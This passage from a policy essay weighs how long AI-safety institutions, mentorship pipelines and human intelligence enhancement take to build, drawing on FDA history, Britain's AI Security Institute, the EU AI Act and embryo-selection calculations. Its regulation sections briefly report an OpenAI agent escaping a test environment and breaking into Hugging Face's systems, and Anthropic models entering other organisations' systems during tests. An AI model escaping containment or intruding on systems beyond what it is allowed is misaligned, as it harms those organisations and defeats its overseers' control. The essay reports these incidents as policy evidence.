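| One new mentor each, 10% leave a year, 500 posts | 166 | 274 | 454 | 500 | 500 |

The number of trainees who go on to mentor others makes the biggest difference. If each mentor produces one new mentor and 10% leave, the number of mentors grows by about 13% a year, faster than the 11.1% needed to outweigh a 10% annual hazard. If each produces half a new mentor on average, the number grows by less than 4% a year, too slowly to outweigh even a 5% hazard. Training might still be worthwhile for the research that trainees do, but the promise of exponential growth would no longer be a good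 reason to fund it. For a group of 100 mentors to double in four years while training as many fellows as MATS had in its first four, about 22% of those fellows would need to become mentors.

Training is lost when skills go out of date, much as it is when people leave. Someone who learns to study one kind of AI model may have little to teach if another kind replaces it, and AI may take over some junior work before today's students finish training. General research training should last longer. Romer cites computer science, which universities established as a discipline in the 1960s and whose benefits were still growing forty years later, even though computers had changed enormously. If transformative AI is likely to arrive late, it makes sense to teach people how to design experiments and choose problems, though a three-month fellow may do better to learn the tools researchers use now.

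A limit on posts reduces the value of starting early. Once all 500 posts are full and 10% of mentors leave each year, about 172 posts open every four years for 500 newly trained people, so only about a third of them can become mentors. If the programme had started four years later, there would still be 500 mentors in year 20. Without the limit, the same delay would reduce the number of mentors in year 20 from 1,246 to 752. Early training is therefore much more useful for a late arrival if universities, companies and governments also create senior posts for the people who finish.

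## How long it takes to build regulators and scientific bodies

Some of those senior posts would be in regulators and scientific bodies, which also take time to build. Before a new regulator can stop a company from releasing a dangerous product, it needs legal powers, technical staff, reliable ways to measure danger, experience of earlier cases, and enough trust that companies cooperate instead of hiding things. A government can work on several of these at once, for example by hiring staff while its parliament debates a law. Experience of cases builds up more sequentially, because officials can learn from a decision only after they make it.

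### Fifty-six years of drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. It got its main powers over medicines from three laws, passed in 1906, 1938 and 1962.

The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act followed public anger about filthy meat-packing plants and quack remedies rather than a single disaster. It banned interstate trade in misbranded and adulterated food, drinks and drugs (Agres, *100 Years*). Congress added a ban on false therapeutic claims in 1912. Officials could then act against a company that lied about a medicine, but companies could still sell untested medicines with honest labels.

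In 1933 the FDA asked for a complete revision of the law, and a bill reached the Senate, beginning what the FDA's chronology calls a five-year legislative battle. In 1937, before the bill had passed, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, many of them children, because its maker had used a poisonous solvent. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the ingredients were exactly what the maker had claimed. It had broken the law only by using the word "elixir", which was reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

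The following June, President Roosevelt signed a law that required manufacturers to show a drug was safe before selling it and allowed officials to inspect factories. But the law had a weakness, according to the FDA's account. Applications were approved automatically if officials didn't act on them within a certain time, so an overworked office could let a dangerous drug through.

The FDA reviewed some 13,000 applications between 1938 and 1962, according to PharmExec. In 1962 the press reported that one of its medical officers, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. Pregnant women in other countries had taken it, and thousands of their babies had severe malformations. The reports increased support for stronger laws, and that year Congress required companies to prove that a drug works before the FDA could approve it. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy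 of Sciences to assess the effectiveness of 4,000 older drugs it had approved on safety alone.

For much of those 56 years, the FDA was held back by a lack of legal power rather than a lack of expertise. Its officials knew by 1933 that the old law was inadequate, and the agency began reviewing applications soon after Congress gave it the power. By the time of thalidomide it had more than twenty years of practice, though we can't tell whether ten would have been enough. The FDA also had an advantage over AI regulators. Scientists in the 1930s already knew how to test a solvent for toxicity, so Congress only had to make companies do it, whereas no reliable test exists yet for some dangers of AI.

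### A testing institute in three years

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how quickly a government can build technical capacity when it doesn't wait for a law. The government founded it in 2023. By the end of March 2026, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026), it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, secured access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff. It had also published a report on trends in frontier AI and released Inspect, an open-source platform for testing models.

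AISI grew quickly by hiring people who could already do the work. It describes itself as able to operate like a start-up inside government, with senior staff who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and notes that many of its staff took a pay cut to join. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October 2026, enough to cover nearly two years of spending at the current rate.

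The institute has already produced useful work. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, and that they needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

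But AISI can't stop a release. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the institute isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Companies don't have to let it test new models before release, or act if it disagrees with their safety assessments. The MPs want a separate regulator. It would be able to pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

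The government was slow to act on this even before the MPs reported. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes an earlier promise to give the institute a legal basis and to consult shortly on binding rules for the most powerful models. In November 2026 the MPs still found no legal framework for frontier AI. The government promised further protections that autumn, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they included no new regulatory power and no timetable.

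AISI also has much less case experience than a mature regulator. Thirty models in under three years is about one a month, and its staff mostly find flaws for the company to fix. They don't have to decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable, which is the hardest part of a regulator's job, and they may not yet have the methods to decide it. The institute warned the prime minister in a November letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

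### How long AI laws take

The European Union instead began with a law. Its executive, the European Commission, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act places duties on makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and stricter duties on "high-risk" uses of AI.

| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | – |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
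| Duties on general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| High-risk duties begin for uses such as recruitment, credit and policing | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk duties begin for products such as medical devices and lifts | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

In July 2026, a package of EU amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the last two dates by 16 and 12 months. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. So the law was ready before the measurement methods and organisations needed to apply it. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms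 that they still stood on 3 December 2026. In the United States, Illinois has also chosen 2028 to start its AI audits.

The rules for general-purpose AI models took less time than the table suggests. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, and legislators added one during the negotiations. The Commission had enforcement powers three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

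The EU therefore has powers that Britain lacks, but fewer people to use them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, had 36 staff in its evaluation unit when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

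A harder case had already come up in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office asked both companies for details, but by October it had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Many lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told journalists that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* expects this broad reading to lead to the first court battles. More than five years after the proposal, the limits of the Commission's powers are still unclear.

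### How long scientific assessment takes

Governments also need scientific bodies that can tell them what researchers agree on. Governments set up the best-known model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. The International AI Safety Report took less time. A group of governments commissioned it at a British summit in November 2023, and an interim version came out in May 2024. Britain's technology secretary at the time sent the final version to a parliamentary committee in January 2025 (Kyle, 2025), and a second edition followed a year later.

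A first assessment therefore took one or two years in both fields. The IPCC took much longer to reach firm conclusions. In 1990 it couldn't say with confidence that people were already warming the planet. In 1995 it found "a discernible human influence" on the climate, and in 2021 it called that influence unequivocal. Much of that delay was because scientists needed decades of climate measurements and better models. AI researchers get new systems to study every few months, so evidence can build up faster, but some of it also goes out of date faster.

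The two bodies also give governments different roles. Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. But the process is slow. The panel finished its fifth assessment in 2014 and its sixth in 2023, and an AI report on that schedule would be obsolete before publication. The yearly AI report is faster because governments nominate advisers but the scientists decide what it says. As a result, no government has formally accepted its conclusions. Speed matters more if transformative AI arrives early. If it arrives late, a slower process that commits governments to shared findings could be worth building alongside the yearly report.

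### If AI spreads over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think institutions should take priority over other investments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings, production lines and jobs, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In medicine, for example, a good exam result isn't enough to show that a model can safely make a hospital's decisions.

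If AI transforms society gradually, institutions have no single deadline to meet. If the change is spread evenly over thirty years, a regulator that takes ten years to build will be in place for the last two-thirds of it. Dangers would also appear in one industry after another, giving officials time to learn and correct early mistakes. Building institutions would then be the main task, rather than a hedge against being wrong about early arrival.

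Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Their proposals include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They argue that these measures help under many forecasts, whereas restricting access could concentrate power and leave fewer people working on defences.

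*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply that year, points out that people have taken up AI much faster than earlier technologies, including in professions where one might expect caution. A more serious objection is that AI could become dangerous without spreading through the economy. A company could use it to automate its own research and build far more capable systems before most hospitals or factories had changed.

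The events of 2026 give both sides some support. The Hugging Face attack started in a company's own tests, so slow adoption elsewhere gave no protection. AISI warned in its letter that AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer". But Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, and the attack left its other customers' models and datasets untouched. Resilience worked in that case, though a more capable attacker might have done much more damage.

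Relying on institutions alone would require a lot of confidence that AI will be adopted slowly. But the two camps disagree more about how much depends on these institutions than about what to build. In a joint article in late 2025, people from both camps agreed that governments should build the capacity to track and understand what AI companies are doing. The critics' argument mainly affects what kind of institution to build. A regulator that checks only products on sale is useful if AI spreads slowly, while one that can also look inside companies is useful whether AI spreads slowly or quickly.

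### Wrong rules, capture and lost support

One objection to building institutions early is that they may fix the wrong rules in place. The first draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI by use and had to be changed when general-purpose models took off. The Act's treatment of testing may need changing too. Rules can be hard to replace once companies and officials have organised their work around them. American officials asked for a replacement for the 1906 food and drug law after 27 years, and it took another five years to get one.

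This is a stronger argument against detailed rules than against expertise. AISI's testers can switch to a new kind of model without asking parliament, and a law can give officials the right to inspect models while leaving the tests to later guidance. Ord's preference for general-purpose resources supports the same conclusion.

Companies may also capture a regulator, so that it serves them instead of the public. A House of Lords committee called this risk "real and growing" in AI, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Public bodies depend on AI companies for access to models, experienced recruits and sometimes resources. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Waiting to build a regulator wouldn't obviously reduce the risk, since the companies may be richer and more powerful later.

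Separating science from enforcement could reduce the problem. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to remain a technical body without regulatory powers, and the MPs' plan for a separate regulator would allow this. AISI could then keep working closely with developers, while other officials made the decisions that cost those companies money. The regulator would still need some technical staff, or it would have to accept AISI's judgement without being able to check it.

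Political support can also disappear. In February 2025 a British minister changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. In a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), he said the new name reflected the work its staff had always done on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. Its funding has survived so far. Its American counterpart has fared worse. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An institution that takes ten years to mature has to survive several elections, and the basic calculation of its chance of maturing in time leaves this out.

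Governments can build institutions quickly after a crisis, which might seem to make early work unnecessary. Congress passed the 1938 drug law within a year of the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. After the AI incidents of 2026, the British government set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

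But both drug crises came after years of preparation. A bill had been before Congress since 1933, and Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. The deaths in 1937 and the reports about thalidomide in 1962 gave politicians a reason to finish work that others had begun. AISI could publish on Mythos within six days because it already had the staff and methods. Relying on a crisis is much riskier with AI, because the first serious one might be too big to recover from.

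### What can be built in months

Governments can ban a clearly defined product quickly. The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December, about four months after the package entered into force, but the Commission was still working on guidance to explain it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that comments on the draft are open until January 2027.

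Governments can provide money, send requests for information and set up a small testing team within months if they can hire trained people. Building a team the size of AISI takes two or three years. So if transformative AI arrives in 2029, enlarging an existing institute and giving it a legal right to test models will probably do more good than founding a new regulator.

A regulator's powers can take years to settle after it receives them. In 1950, twelve years after the FDA gained the power to review new drugs, an appeals court was still settling its authority to take unsafe or ineffective ones off the market. AI regulators will also have to define what level of danger is unacceptable, which the MPs list as the first gap in Britain's safeguards. Companies may cooperate with testers who help them fix flaws, but nobody knows how they will behave when a regulator cancels a launch worth billions.

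If a government began drafting a law in December 2026 and moved as fast as the EU, its regulator would have enforcement powers in the spring of 2032 and five years of experience with cases by 2037. That fits a lag of about five years before a regulator has enforcement powers, and about ten before it can make difficult decisions and defend them.

Preparation could shorten the first part considerably. Suppose officials draft the law, develop the tests and train the staff in advance, cutting the time between politicians' decision to act and a working power from 5.3 years to two. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, this raises the chance of having the power in place before transformative AI arrives from 76% to 90%, counting from the politicians' decision. At 10%, the chance rises from 57% to 81%. Preparation adds more when AI is likely to arrive sooner, so people who expect early arrival have a good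 reason to fund it, even if they think a mature regulator would come too late.

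## Human intelligence enhancement and its delay of a generation

Germline enhancement would take however many years researchers need to develop a method, plus about two decades for the first children to grow up. Officials can draft a regulator's laws before politicians ask for them, but nobody can shorten the time children take to grow up. Parents can already use the weakest method, which is to choose among the embryos they would have had anyway. The methods that might produce the extraordinary researchers Yudkowsky and Soares want during a halt still depend on biology that nobody has mastered in humans.

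### How polygenic scores work

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, almost all of them only slightly. Geneticists look for them in genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They then build a polygenic score, which counts the relevant variants in one person's DNA and gives more weight to those more strongly linked to intelligence.

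A polygenic score is more accurate if it explains more of the variation between people. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested some of the best scores of the time in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. The score for intelligence explained about 4% of the variation among young Greek men, and the score for height explained about 24% in a group of Ashkenazi Jewish couples.

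Figures like these can overstate how well a score will compare embryos. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that people with similar DNA often live in the same regions and share social circumstances. A score may therefore partly reflect someone's background, which doesn't help parents choose because all their embryos share it. Scores for height and IQ also work considerably worse outside European populations, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

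### What parents gain by choosing an embryo

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and calculate its score, and the parents can then implant the embryo with the highest one. Compared with choosing at random, the average benefit is

mean gain = expected best of *n* standard normal draws × spread of predicted scores among siblings

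The spread is a standard deviation in IQ points. The variance of scores among siblings is half that in the whole population, so the spread is 15 × *r* ÷ √2, where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ and *r* is the correlation between score and IQ (the square root of the share of variation in IQ that the score explains).

Suppose a couple has ten embryos and the score explains 10% of the variation. Then *r* is 0.316, and the spread is 15 × 0.316 ÷ 1.41, or about 3.4 points. The best of ten random draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is about 5 IQ points. The table gives results for other cases, assuming that every embryo could become a healthy child.

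| Embryos | Score explains 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, though a simpler approximation that Karavani and colleagues use gives a factor of 1.7. A polygenic score that explains four times as much of the variation also doubles the gain. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos. With the scores available in 2019, Karavani and colleagues put the gain at about 2.5 IQ points for five embryos and 3 for ten.

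These are averages, and individual children vary widely. In one example, average parents choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation. The child's expected IQ is about 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and there is about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100.

Karavani and colleagues also looked at the heights of adult children in 28 large families. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

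Many embryos never become children, which reduces the gain from selecting among them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis based on the technology of 2016–17, estimates this loss using data from two groups of IVF patients. With the best score of 2016, the top embryo out of ten would have been about 3 points above average. After allowing for the number of eggs collected, abnormal embryos, damage from freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage, the analysis puts the feasible gain at 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Young, fertile couples would probably lose less, but they would have to undergo an expensive, invasive procedure they don't otherwise need.

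### What the newest scores can do

The newest figures come from Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells embryo screening and announced a new intelligence score in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) summarises the company's white paper. Nucleus says it trained the score on data from about 500,000 people and tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large collection of British health and genetic data. It claims that the score explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings, and that the best of ten embryos would be about 7 points above their average, or about 5 points with five embryos.

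The 14-point gain the company's founder advertised is the gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who don't screen will usually get an embryo close to the average, so the gain from screening is less than 14 points.

The 7-point claim agrees with the formula, which gives 7.1 points for a score that explains 19%. Testing on siblings also deals with the problem of shared background. But Nucleus reached 19% by adjusting its result upwards because the Biobank's reasoning test is unreliable, so the gain depends on whether it made that adjustment correctly. The company also has an interest in reporting a high figure.

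Even so, a sceptic's estimate is similar. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulates 100,000 families and finds a gain of 6 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. Its author points out that when a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the scores differ by 8 points on average. The sceptic and the company therefore disagree more about whether the gain is worth having than about its size.

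A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's finding doesn't refute the 7-point claim, because a score can raise the average and still usually miss the best embryo, as the height data show. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, went further in December 2025 and said that clinics shouldn't use this kind of screening yet, but parents can still buy it. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that another company, Herasight, also screens embryos for IQ, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reported in December 2026 that Nucleus was offering predictions of intelligence.

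A 7-point gain would matter more for a large group than for one family. Out of 100,000 children with average parents, about 135 would normally have an IQ above 145. If all the parents chose from ten embryos and Nucleus's figures were right, that number would rise to about 450. A country could get several times as many exceptionally able people this way, but few or none would be more able than the most able people alive today.

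This fits an early forecast by Shulman and Bostrom in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014). They expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years, though the effects could build up over several generations. They thought much larger changes would be possible if researchers could make human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

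### Eggs from stem cells and repeated selection

The number of eggs limits ordinary embryo selection. If a laboratory could turn a woman's skin cells into stem cells, and those into eggs, a couple could choose from hundreds of embryos. With a genetic score that explains 20% of the variation in intelligence, choosing from a hundred embryos instead of five would raise the gain from 5.5 IQ points to about 12. Losses during IVF would also matter less, because the second- or third-best embryo would score nearly as high as the best.

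Researchers have made eggs from stem cells in mice, but progress with human cells has been slower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* notes that some researchers were talking about using the technique to help infertile couples within five or ten years. Nearly ten years later, Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* still describes stem-cell biology as the remaining work, although he thinks the field is fairly close.

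The same technology would make repeated selection possible. A laboratory would make eggs and sperm from stem cells, fertilise the eggs, pick the embryos with the highest scores, derive new stem cells from them and start again. Only the final embryos would become children. *Iterated embryo selection* explains that this would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time it takes one person to grow up. The process could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm.

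If each round added 5 points, as in the worked example, six rounds would add 30. Later rounds would probably add less, because selection gradually uses up the variation it relies on and a score may become less accurate as embryos grow less like the people in the original studies. The first such embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million, according to rough figures in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, and might not be related to the parents who raised them. Few couples would want that, so repeated selection could remain rare even after it worked.

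### Embryo editing

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it doesn't depend on having many embryos. However, researchers must know which variants cause a difference. Selection can use a variant that is merely inherited alongside the real cause, but editing that variant would achieve nothing.

Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, estimate that in about thirty years it may be technically possible to edit tens or hundreds of the variants that cause common diseases. They calculate, for example, that changing ten variants would cut the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%. They didn't model intelligence, though they think editing could conceivably change it a lot.

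The heart disease result depends on rare variants that give strong protection, and fewer variants may have such large effects on intelligence. Visscher and colleagues say that a single variant usually changes a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take at least a hundred changes.

Visscher and colleagues also discuss the risks. Editing tools can change the wrong part of the genome, and the edits might not have their intended effect. If ten edits are expected to contribute equally to a change in a trait such as blood pressure, and two have no effect, the gain falls by a fifth. Many variants also affect several traits, and it is very hard to predict how a new combination of variants will affect a developing embryo.

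Eight days after Visscher and colleagues' paper appeared, *Nature* published a critical response, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), which argues that the technology has considerable risks and uncertain benefits. Visscher and colleagues had already acknowledged many of the risks. The dispute is partly about how much weight to give calculations that assume most of those problems don't arise, and nothing in it suggests that editing for intelligence will be ready soon.

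Editing a few variants is much closer. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited to try to make them immune to HIV. Past attempts to edit embryos with CRISPR, the most widely used editing tool, often damaged chromosomes or changed the wrong DNA, according to The Hastings Center's *Off Target*. In 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University released a preprint on base editing, a newer technique that changes individual letters of DNA. Nucleus had a role in the research and hopes to bring such technologies into clinics, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos*.

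Several start-ups have begun working on embryo editing since 2025. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who left a university to help launch one, told Undark (2026) that for six years he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take it towards the clinic. More money could speed up research on safety and accuracy, but a company that can safely change one letter of DNA would still be far from safely changing a hundred.

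### When the children would be adults

If a couple chooses an embryo in 2027, their child could be born in 2028 and would turn 18 in 2046. Some people do important mathematics at that age, but 25 is a more realistic age to start running research projects. The table uses a hazard rate of 5% a year and counts from the end of 2026. Its first date is possible now, and its last follows Visscher and colleagues' estimate. The two in between are assumptions, because progress in stem-cell research is hard to forecast.

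| Method | First births | Children turn 18 | Children turn 25 | Chance that AI has not arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ordinary IVF embryos | 2028 | 2046 | 2053 | 25% |
| Choosing among hundreds of embryos | 2037 | 2055 | 2062 | 16% |
| Repeated selection | 2042 | 2060 | 2067 | 12% |
| Editing tens or hundreds of variants | 2056 | 2074 | 2081 | 6% |

Even if transformative AI takes another twenty years, the oldest children selected as embryos today will only just have left school, and their IQs will average only a few points higher than they would have otherwise. The stronger methods help only if transformative AI arrives in the second half of the 2050s or later.

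The chances in the last column are low but not negligible, and they are higher for someone who is unsure of the hazard. If the hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 10% a year, repeated selection has more than a one in five chance of finishing in time. That could be enough to justify a research programme if its success would greatly reduce the risk from AI. At a 5% hazard, ordinary embryo selection is twice as likely as repeated selection to finish in time, but its payoff is far smaller, so it is much harder to justify in this way.

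### Whether adults could be enhanced sooner

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Possible methods include drugs, transplants of brain cells, editing genes in the adult brain, and brain–computer interfaces, which connect electronics to the brain. Benson-Tilsen agrees that an adult method would be better if it worked sooner, and says he would probably join a Manhattan Project-scale effort to develop one. Without that much money, he doubts that adult methods would be faster.

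His main reason is a lack of data. Geneticists can learn which variants go with higher intelligence by studying people who are already alive, but researchers testing whether a brain implant makes someone smarter have to build it, find a volunteer and wait, perhaps for a year, for one result. Volunteers also get better at intelligence tests with practice, which makes an implant's effect harder to measure. Animal experiments can show whether an implant is safe but reveal little about human reasoning. If each design takes a few years and researchers need many designs, the work could take decades.

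Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* adds that adult brains are less flexible than children's, and that the skull, the immune system and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver drugs, cells or electrodes throughout the brain. Someone with an enhanced brain might still need years to develop new ways of thinking. Visscher and colleagues also identify the brain as a tissue that gene therapy has trouble reaching, even though regulators in Britain and the United States have approved a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease.

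These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but adult methods have a head start of about two decades. Suppose repeated selection is ready in 2041 and produces its first 25-year-old researchers in 2067. An adult method that took until 2055 to develop would still be useful twelve years earlier. Benson-Tilsen's claim that adult enhancement isn't clearly faster therefore holds only if adult methods have a good chance of taking until the 2060s or never working. He thinks this is plausible because nobody has a practical adult method likely to produce a large gain, whereas he sees a clear route for germline methods.

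His comparison may also be too generous to germline work. He says it probably doesn't need a full test from embryo to adult, because so many people already carry the variants. That is reasonable for a gain of a few points but less convincing for people several standard deviations beyond their parents, since few or no living people have similar combinations of variants. If governments wanted to see how the first group turned out before allowing stronger methods, they would add another generation to the wait.

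### Side effects and the safety of new combinations

The risk to a child depends on how far a method departs from ordinary reproduction. Choosing among a couple's own embryos creates no new kind of genome, because any of those embryos might have become their child. But Carmi Lab warns that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia, so parents who select for intelligence may unknowingly raise the risk of those conditions.

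*New cause area*, a post proposing that effective altruists fund human intelligence enhancement, prompted a debate about this. Its author answered a similar worry about side effects by saying that the correlation between IQ and autism is only about 0.2, and that most other psychiatric conditions tend to go with lower IQ. Parents could also select against autism directly. This is a reasonable answer for known side effects, but parents who select for several traits at once will gain less on each.

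Repeated selection and large-scale editing carry more risk, because they could create genetic combinations that have never existed. Visscher and colleagues suggest that governments could limit editing to combinations already found in healthy people. That limit might still let parents have children as capable as the most capable people alive today. But it would exclude the researchers beyond Einstein's level whom Yudkowsky and Soares want, so their plan requires accepting the risk of new combinations.

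### Eugenics and unequal access

From the late nineteenth century, supporters of eugenics tried to control who had children. Several countries forcibly sterilised people whom officials considered unfit, and Nazi Germany also committed mass murder. Visscher and colleagues think gene editing can be kept apart from this history if it is voluntary, if counsellors don't push parents towards a choice, and if governments don't impose their own idea of a good life. They acknowledge that undemocratic governments might use it coercively.

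One critic in the debate under *New cause area* doubted that good intentions would be enough, because people who develop the technology won't control how others use it, and societies have often treated groups they considered genetically inferior with great cruelty. The author replied that there would be no clear line between enhanced and unenhanced people, because parents would use the technology to different degrees and the children would vary widely. That is probably true of the early, weak methods, but it would be less true if only a small group had access to repeated selection.

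If a government or charity wants smarter children because they might solve a problem with AI, it has a motive to pressure the parents, and later the children. *New cause area* proposes a "motivational firewall", so that parents decide for their own reasons and nobody uses the benefit to humanity to justify coercion. This protects families, but a funder then can't count on the children becoming AI researchers.

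Another critic said that reopening the subject drives people away from effective altruism and damages its reputation in poorer countries. Funders should count that as a drawback even if they think the technology is acceptable, because it could make their other work less effective.

Unequal access is a problem even without coercion. Visscher and colleagues calculated that genome editing would increase inequality in disease risk as the first people used it, and would reduce it below its original level only after more than half the population had edited genomes. Public funding could help reach that point sooner. In a discussion under *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, one participant argues that the technology should eventually be cheap and that slow uptake would give governments time to respond. But IVF would have to become far more common before half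 of all children could benefit.

### The law on selecting and editing embryos

Governments regulate embryo selection and embryo editing differently. Carmi Lab says polygenic embryo screening is legal in at least the United States, while Visscher and colleagues say that many countries allow embryo testing only to prevent serious disease. He Jiankui broke Chinese rules and went to prison. Scientific American describes an informal moratorium on editing human embryos and reports that an international commission set out conditions in 2020 under which a society might accept germline editing.

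Recent progress in embryo editing has led to calls for tighter limits. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, wants a temporary moratorium on heritable editing. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue against using it for at least ten years, because they see little medical need for it and consider its safety unproven and its ethical problems unresolved.

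A ten-year ban on edited births would only slightly weaken the AI case for enhancement if laboratory research continued. Researchers probably need more than ten years to learn how to edit many variants safely, and other methods of enhancement don't require editing. A ban on making embryos from eggs derived from stem cells would be a much bigger obstacle, because producing hundreds of embryos and doing repeated selection both depend on those eggs.

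Laws may also differ between countries. Visscher and colleagues cite a survey in which 64% of respondents in India supported germline editing for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed. If one country allowed it, others might feel pressure to follow to avoid falling behind. That would bring the technology more money and users but make it harder for any government to insist on waiting for evidence of safety.

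### Whether smarter people would make AI safer

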